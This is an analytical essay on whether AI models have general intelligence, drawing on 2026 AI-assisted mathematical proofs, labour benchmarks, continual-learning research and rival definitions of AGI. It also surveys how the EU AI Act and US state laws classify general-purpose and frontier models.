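The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a smooth formula. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Anthropic's Claude. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement that it has "full confidence" in the proof.

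The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem, counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions. For a given degree, more repeats at each solution give a tighter bound.

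Mathematicians normally detect repeated roots by differentiating, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. There, each theta lift in a chain serves as one repeat. Theta lifts are existing operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed a chain whose length is the square root of the range being studied, so a range of a million numbers would need a thousand lifts.

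Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were both in the literature, but no one had managed to put them together. Even if Claude only recombined what it had read, its proof counts against Chollet's claim that models are very bad at recombination.

The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage compares the discovery to finding a book in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book, and writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Alpöge "found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf". Chollet similarly describes a model as a database, but a database holds only what somebody put there. Nearly every book in the Library of Babel is nonsense, so finding the right one requires an extraordinarily good search. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that the wording made Alpöge sound too passive, and doesn't know how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill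 and how much from better models and more computing power.

### An operator that leaves nothing in place

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space has some smaller family of elements that it never takes out of that family. A Hilbert space here is an infinite-dimensional space in which lengths and angles make sense, and an operator is a rule for transforming its elements. For example, one such rule moves every number in an infinite list one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. Lists that begin with a zero still begin with a zero afterwards, so they stay in the same family.

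In December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem found by an internal Claude model. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes it as a rule built from stacked blocks that each make tiny shifts. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three separate checking programs and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. This matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier.

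The idea that a counterexample might exist was therefore familiar, and shifts are among the first operators that students learn about. But the answer was not clear from the literature. In 2023, Enflo himself posted an argument that no counterexample exists in a Hilbert space. A model that repeated the most recent expert opinion in its training data might well have given the wrong answer.

### What the proofs do to premise 2

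Roitblat had written that current models could repeat a published insight but couldn't find one where no answer was known, which is no longer true. Seeing the cost of matrix multiplication as a question about polynomials is the kind of change of view he illustrated with his dominoes and chessboard example. He could still point out that people chose the problems and that Alpöge chose the approach. This objection applies less to the circuit bound in OpenAI's paper, since nobody had chosen that problem.

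A sceptic would do better to reply that mathematics is the ideal subject for a fitted model. The web contains an enormous number of proofs, and a program such as Lean can check whether a new one is correct, so mathematics meets both of ARC Prize's conditions for success. On this view, all three results involve new tasks in a known domain and are not evidence about new domains.

Checking also makes large-scale search possible. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of writing and checking the proof in Lean. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and the system passed useful findings between them. A checker can find the one agent that succeeds among 10,000, but a company can't run 10,000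 versions of a marketing campaign and keep only the best.

But scale alone doesn't explain the matrix proof, because the model found a different approach from the one researchers had been using. They had searched for better exponents by computer for years, but kept refining a method that had little room left for improvement.

Elliptic curves show that having both advantages doesn't guarantee a new idea. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 in about three months. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so AI extended an old method without replacing it. Whether ranks have an upper limit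 is still unknown. Three months is a short time to find a new idea, though, and human experts hadn't found one in 20 years either.

### Freelance projects

Work without an answer key is a better test of the sceptic's reply. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including animations, architectural plans, product designs, video editing and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer and has to produce finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

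In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects, about six of the 240. Many failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts and videos that were far too short. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a pass rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Completing these projects is much less impressive than proving the Riemann hypothesis, since any competent freelancer could do them. So the sceptic is right that models are strongest where text is plentiful and answers are checkable. But if models could improve only in such fields, the score should not have risen about sixteenfold in 13 months. Either some of the skill transfers from checkable subjects, as Yin and colleagues found on a small scale, or developers have found ways to train models on work that only a person or another model can judge. In the second case, developers can train models in more fields than the argument assumes.

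The index is also a poor measure of how well systems handle unfamiliar work. Each project is new, but designing a logo or drawing a floor plan is a familiar kind of task, and the training data probably contain thousands of examples. Fable 5.2 failed 58.7% of the projects, which is evidence that it is unreliable at familiar work, not that it cannot cope with unfamiliar work. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent never has to find out what the client really wanted.

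### Agents in business

Somebody who runs a business constantly has to learn from feedback that is slow and hard to interpret. If sales fall in March, the cause could be the price, the weather or a competitor. In a trial reported in December 2026, AI agents ran 15 real businesses, and all of them lost money.

This fits the view that models do badly where nobody has written down the answers or built a checker. But new businesses run by people also often lose money at first. To blame the losses on the agents' narrowness, one would need to know how human owners did running the same businesses with the same starting capital and time.

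An earlier and much smaller experiment shows more clearly how an agent goes wrong. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It could search the web, set prices, write to suppliers and keep notes. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and turned down an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks that it could have bought for $15. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, the model agreed and said it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

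The model had no trouble understanding the objection. A person who had understood it equally well would probably have remembered it the following week.

### Learning on the job

An agent with fixed weights can carry information from one week to the next only by storing it outside those weights, usually in files that its harness puts back into the prompt. This works well for anything the agent can write down, such as a supplier's address, a customer's complaint, a rule it has confirmed or a program it can run again. The game-playing systems tested on ARC-AGI-3 learned this way, and so did the agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which built on each other's intermediate results.

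Keeping notes works less well for a skill. A new employee who has handled 500 customers doesn't consult a list of 500 lessons before answering the next one. An agent has to recognise that a situation calls for a note, then find the right one. If it writes a note for every case, the notes become too long to read each time, but if it summarises them, it has to guess which details will matter later. It may also trust a wrong note for weeks.

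An alternative is to keep training the weights on the agent's experience, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, a severe form of negative transfer. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model forgot when they taught it new facts. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights.

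They then tried a model that has many memory slots but uses only a few for each input. They updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, uses in-context learning to train a model on new skills. One copy of the model gets a demonstration of the skill in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The researchers train another copy, which doesn't get the demonstration, to respond as the teacher would. This stores in the model's weights what it had picked up only temporarily from its prompt. Because the teacher is the same model, its answers stay close to what the model would have produced anyway, so the training disturbs less of its other knowledge. In their experiments,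 one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

The models in these experiments learned a few skills in a laboratory, far less than an employee learns in a year on the job. The researchers also chose what the models would learn, whereas an employee decides what is worth learning. Still, developers choose to keep weights fixed, so this is not a permanent property of trained models.

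### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can be fairly sure that the proof of the 9/4 exponent wasn't on the web before OpenAI's model found it. But they can't tell how much the model's training had prepared it to find the proof, because they don't know whether OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar problems about polynomials and tensors or on none at all.

Unpublished work makes this even harder, because an idea that is missing from every published paper may still have been in the data. Shepherd reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether his and Alpöge's private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, informed the company's work on Navier–Stokes. Nobody outside the company can settle that question by reading the proof.

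Another unknown is how often the systems fail. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counts 372 results in OpenAI's release of 6 October. That would be a very high success rate if the company's model had tried 400 problems, but if it had tried 100,000, the successes might be the problems closest to its training. The *Remote Labor Index* counts failures too, but outsiders don't know how many similar freelance projects a developer has bought and used for training.

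The proofs themselves give limited help in tracing where their ideas came from. According to Aaronson, almost no human had understood any of them when OpenAI released its results in October. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, complained that the one she was reading mentioned earlier works without discussing them. Mathematicians traced the ideas in the matrix proof themselves. By 9 November, Doğan and colleagues could list seven other papers that had simplified or extended it, and such work has made it possible to say which parts date from the 1980s. Mathematicians have barely started this work for the Riemann hypothesis.

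## Whether human intelligence is general, and what AGI should mean

Premise 3 is that general intelligence means coping with situations one was not prepared for. People are the usual example, but in December 2025 two of the best-known AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general.

### General or universal?

On a podcast, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He called our impression of being general "simply an illusion". His example was chess, where a strong player has to search a huge tree of moves and replies. People lack the memory for this, so computers beat us easily.

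Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called both human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as LLMs) approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Hassabis also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

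The appeal to Turing machines establishes only a weak kind of generality. With enough paper and patience, a person could beat the world chess champion by working through a chess program by hand, but any programmable machine can follow a program, even a machine that learns nothing. A program that tries every possible answer in turn will also eventually solve any problem whose answer it can check. Since such simple machines are general in this sense, if people are special, it must be because they learn quickly. Hassabis also includes foundation models in his argument, so if it makes people general, it makes LLMs general too.

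His remark about chess and the 747 is a better argument, because evolution can't have prepared anyone to design aircraft. But the 747 took many engineers, working with drawings, instruments and centuries of written physics. If people get credit for what they do with that much help, a model should get credit for what it does with a harness and a file of notes.

### A formula for universal intelligence

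The standard definition of universal intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg later founded DeepMind with Hassabis and others. The informal version is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ is the score and π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from the history of observations, rewards and actions so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that sends back observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

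Suppose one environment gives a reward whenever the agent does something different from last time, and its shortest description takes 10 bits. An agent that earns the full reward there adds 1/1,024 to its score. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds 1/2^1000, which has about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Deep Blue, which plays only chess, therefore gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation.

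They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. Some weighting is unavoidable, though, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally.

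Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very high on their measure of universal intelligence. Much of the brain handles information from the human senses, which makes it "quite specialised", and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with it. So the paper that defined the measure already contained LeCun's point that human intelligence is specialised. Nobody can check their suspicion by calculating the scores, because the scores depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general.

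Every agent in the formula is a fixed function from a history to an action, including AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. AIXI learns because its history grows, though its rule for using that history never changes. An LLM with fixed weights and a growing record of its work has the same form, but far less ability. So, at least under this definition, premise 1 can't show that a model is narrow.

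The formula also gives full credit for built-in knowledge, which counts against a system under Chollet's measure, skill-acquisition efficiency. The amount of computing an agent uses doesn't affect its score, but learning from little data raises it, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it is learning.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth coauthor consider two reasons for calling people general: an educated adult can do a wide range of things, and people can train for almost any job, from medicine to plumbing. They find both reasons circular, because both rely on measuring generality by the tasks people happen to be good at.

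Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and recognising objects. These tasks feel easy to us but are hard for machines, while chess is hard for us and easy for machines. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, shows how far people can adapt to chess, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

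They answer Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The arithmetic supports this. A mind that could store a quadrillion (10^15) bits could represent at most 2^(10^15) different rules, while there are more than 2^(10^18) rules for sorting lists of 60 yes-or-no answers into two groups. But nearly all of these rules are tables with no pattern, like most of the labellings in the no-free-lunch theorems. No learner could predict the rest of such a table from a few examples, so failing to learn them is hardly a weakness specific to humans.

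Goldfeder and colleagues then sort definitions of AGI by two questions. Must the system be able to do the tasks straight away, or only to learn them? And do the tasks include anything at all, anything people can do, or only the important part of either? They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that the popular ones fail:

- Universal intelligence isn't feasible, because a system with finite resources can't do well in every environment. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, and add that energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each.
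- Definitions based on human abilities aren't consistent, because they call human abilities general.
- OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody could measure that without testing an ever-growing list of jobs.

They also expect specialized AI to outperform general AI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its breakthrough by concentrating on that one task. They think an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would probably fold proteins less well than a specialist, because the tasks would compete for the same capacity. That is plausible for proteins and laundry, but Yang, Wang and colleagues found that mixing subjects helped in science and logic. Even if a specialist beats it at every task, an AI can still be general, just as a decathlete who loses to a specialist sprinter is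 still an all-round athlete.

Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and also to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills.

SAI drops the word "general" but keeps the idea behind premise 3. Most people would call a system general if it could learn to beat them at anything they do. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, except that they reject the word "general" and don't want to use people as the benchmark. So under SAI, whether today's models are narrow depends on how fast they adapt, which has to be measured rather than settled by definition.

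The definition needs more detail before it can be used for measurement. Speed could mean using few examples, few actions, little time or little computing. For example, GPT-6 Astra uses few actions but a great deal of computing on ARC-AGI-3. The measurement also depends on what counts as the system. AlphaZero's training procedure adapts very well, but each network it produced could play only one game.

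The definition of SAI may not meet its own criteria either. It leaves "utility" for others to define, but without some limit on which tasks count as useful, SAI would cover everything computable and be as infeasible as universal intelligence. Checking a system against "any task people can do" is also no easier than checking it against OpenAI's list of jobs.

Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems that build a model of the world and plan with it. They doubt that LLMs are the best route, because errors accumulate as an LLM writes. In a lecture they cite, LeCun put the chance of a correct answer at (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *n* is the number of steps. By that formula, a model that made one error per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of writing 17 million correct lines, roughly the length of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis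 that Alpöge released in November 2026. The formula assumes that errors are never fixed, but a system with a proof checker and many attempts can find and correct them.

### Counting what a system can do

Other definitions are based on how much a system can do now. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an influential definition in 2023 that rates performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists its higher levels. A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 were "Emerging AGI", which is below all of these levels.

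According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), "general" here means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that this definition ignores how a system gets its results. Roitblat's objection that a right answer doesn't reveal the method therefore doesn't apply to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme allows only two degrees of generality, narrow and general, and they use five instead. That is an improvement, since a robot that can fold any garment is broader than a chess program and much narrower than an LLM.

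The difficulty is deciding which tasks "most tasks" refers to. Google DeepMind's successor to the scheme, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10 points, and AGI requires all 100.

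| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the definition's official page still gave scores for only these two models, and those scores are probably far out of date. GPT-5 got no credit for a task in which the solver works out a card-sorting rule from feedback on each answer, but Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3, which requires much more of the same ability.

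The zeros for storing memories are more interesting, and the tasks include remembering yesterday's conversation and sticking to a user's corrections over time. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this weakness with "capability contortions", such as putting an entire project into the prompt because the model can't remember it. This takes a lot of computation and fails when the work takes weeks. Claude's office shop had this problem when its staff discounts kept coming back. But people also keep notebooks because their memories are bad, so a model's reliance on notes should count against it only when the notes work poorly.

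A simple total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives weak areas more influence on the total, on the grounds that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. One strict method is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which lowers GPT-5's total from 57% to zero because it scored zero for memory.

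This strictness causes trouble when applied to people. A deaf professor would score below 100% because of the points lost for hearing, but nobody would say that the professor lacked general intelligence. The ten abilities describe a typical human mind very well, but a mind can differ from the typical one and still be general.

### Judging machines as we judge people

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They ask what evidence of intelligence we accept in people. In Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, this evidence falls into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific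 breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Frontier LLMs had met the first two tiers by February, and the mathematical proofs of the following months are good candidates for the third.

Chollet would reject the comparison, as he does for skill at chess. A person has only a few years to learn olympiad mathematics, while a model may have trained on more solved problems than anyone could read in a lifetime. A medal is therefore weaker evidence of a model's ability to learn than of a person's, although it is equally good evidence of mathematical skill.

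Chen and colleagues don't answer LeCun in their comment either. They assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the opposite view as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". They are more persuasive when they criticise sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure at the next step. Howard's account of the training distribution is open to the same criticism.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived even earlier. He separates generality from level of ability, according to Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first LLMs were barely articulate but general, because one could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. That objection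 is about how the models learned, whereas Agüera y Arcas's claim is about what they can do.

### Strange intelligence

An LLM that wins an olympiad medal may also fail the riddle about Alice's brother, though people who solve olympiad problems don't usually get such riddles wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this failure doesn't show that the model never understood anything. They reject the assumption behind that inference, which is that every mind has a place on a single line from stupid to clever, so that one absurd mistake could show that a system is far below us.

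The two philosophers define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. There are a great many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so generality comes in degrees along many dimensions. People have "familiar intelligence", whose strengths and weaknesses we are used to, while AI has "strange intelligence", which can be superhuman at one task and hopeless at a similar one.

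Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes to a picture that people can't see. They cite a 2019 study that found the classifiers were responding consistently to real features in the images that people don't notice. Critics had taken the mistakes as proof that the classifiers had learned nothing about the objects. People also make visual mistakes when they fall for optical illusions, and nobody considers that evidence against human general intelligence.

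Their argument also limits what we can infer from a model's successes. Models do well on IQ tests, but even if high scores go along with wider abilities in people, there is no reason to expect the same of a machine. Likewise, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a system can run a shop.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about isolated failures, but GPT-4's failures followed a pattern. It did worse on ciphers and number bases that are rarer in text, as premise 2 predicts. That pattern is evidence about how GPT-4 worked, even if its intelligence was strange.

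Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale. A system that can do everything another can, and much more, is more general however tasks are weighted. The two philosophers agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. An LLM and an adult are harder to compare because each can do many things that the other can't.

### Verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is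 generally accepted.

The table applies the definitions above to Astra.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks | Yes | The LLMs of 2023 already qualified |
| Chen and colleagues: the evidence we accept in people | Yes | Earlier models had met the first two tiers |
| Morris and colleagues: levels of performance on most non-physical tasks | At least "Emerging" | A higher level depends on which tasks count |
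| Goldfeder and colleagues: fast learning of any human task (SAI, not AGI) | Not shown | It learns new games efficiently, but most human tasks remain untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's ten abilities | Not shown | It has no published score, and would need full marks for memory |
| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work | Probably not | Even the later Claude Fable 5.2 failed most of the *Remote Labor Index* projects |
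| Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score |

The model is the same in every row, so more test results would settle only some of these disagreements. A better memory score could change whether the model counts as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but it would be irrelevant to Agüera y Arcas's argument.

Astra comes closest to SAI's standard on ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer actions than people when it used OpenAI's memory features. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, Kamradt praises the model's improvement in "how efficiently it learns" to handle new environments. His colleague Mike Knoop was more cautious and wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two statements are compatible, because one test of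 fast learning covers very few of the things people can learn.

People can also easily credit Astra with what other systems did. As AGI Society notes, a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Marcus responded to Huang with a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Such a list makes it harder to treat the best results of several models as the work of one general system.

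The definition of AGI once had contractual consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the two companies considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also be worth billions. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

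## How current laws define general and specialised AI

The term AGI doesn't trigger any duty in the main AI laws. It doesn't appear in the definitions in the EU's AI Act or in the laws on frontier models (the most advanced general models) that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025. Lawmakers have instead considered the range of tasks a model can do, the computing used to train it, or its use.

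These laws measure computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per weight for every token of training text. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 21 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 400 billion × 21 trillion, or 5 × 10^25, FLOP to train.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for models and another for the systems that people build from them. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). Such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition gives self-supervised training on large amounts of data as an example, not a requirement, so a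 model trained differently can also qualify. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, such as the next word of a text.

The definition gives no figure for "significant" or "wide". The Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, are a little more specific. The European Commission quotes recital 98 in a question-and-answer document. Under that recital, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion weights and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example.

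In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model will normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts examined eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, whose training had taken from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The final threshold is roughly the amount of computing developers now use to train a model with a billion weights, which is the size given in recital 98.

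*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a model can be general-purpose even if it falls below the indicator's threshold, and that a model above the threshold may not be.

### Large but narrow models

The guidelines' examples show what the Commission means by narrow. According to PYMNTS, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet should be general-purpose, but a model trained with the same amount of computing only to transcribe speech, or only to read text aloud, is not. Technology's Legal Edge also mentions a weather model among the examples.

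The transcriber passes both parts of the indicator, since it has ten times the required computing and generates text. The Commission still excludes it because it can do only one kind of task.

This idea of narrowness differs from the one in premise 2. Under the guidelines, a transcription model would still be narrow even if it perfectly transcribed a language absent from its training data. A chat model competent at enough ordinary tasks would be general-purpose, even if it failed every altered riddle and every sum in base 9.

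A company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model doesn't automatically take on the duties of a model provider, according to PYMNTS. The original developer remains responsible for documenting the general model, even if the other company turns it into a tool for one job.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Article 51 creates a higher category, the general-purpose model with systemic risk. A model in this category must have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act measures against the most advanced general-purpose models rather than against people. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk.

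The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute into this category, after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is therefore a proxy. According to *Recital 111*, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", as well as of capabilities and risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. Releasing the weights publicly doesn't exempt them from these duties, though it can exempt providers of other general-purpose models from some of their paperwork.

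Both categories apply only to general-purpose models. A specialised model can't be classified as having systemic risk under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, however much computing its training takes, unless someone first establishes that it is general-purpose.

### Rules for listed uses

The Act regulates specialised AI mainly through its list of high-risk uses in Annex III. These include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk with only a few thousand weights, and an LLM with a trillion weights isn't high-risk merely because it is large. Systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, are excluded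 from the high-risk category as long as they don't profile people.

If an employer builds its ranking program on an LLM, the rules for general-purpose models apply to the LLM's developer, and the high-risk rules apply to the hiring system. Both parts of the Act can apply at once, so calling the LLM narrow wouldn't move it from one part to the other.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The amendments postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. They didn't change the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10^25 presumption or the list in Annex III.

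In the EU, a model's status as general-purpose can now affect who supervises the products built on it. A company that builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model usually answers to the EU's AI Office for both the model and the chatbot. If an unrelated company builds a similar chatbot on the same model, national authorities normally supervise that chatbot. National authorities supervise some uses in either case, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

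Under the amendments, when somebody turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give the new provider technical access for testing and tell it about the system's known limitations and failure modes. That would help an employer find out, for example, that a system does badly on unusual CVs. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly stated that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use.

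From 2 December 2026, the amendments also prohibit systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban covers systems sold for that purpose. It also covers systems whose design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider hasn't installed reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore fall under a ban on one particular use, even if its developer never intended that use.

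### Frontier models in three American states

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database, 2025). A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes that the developer makes later.

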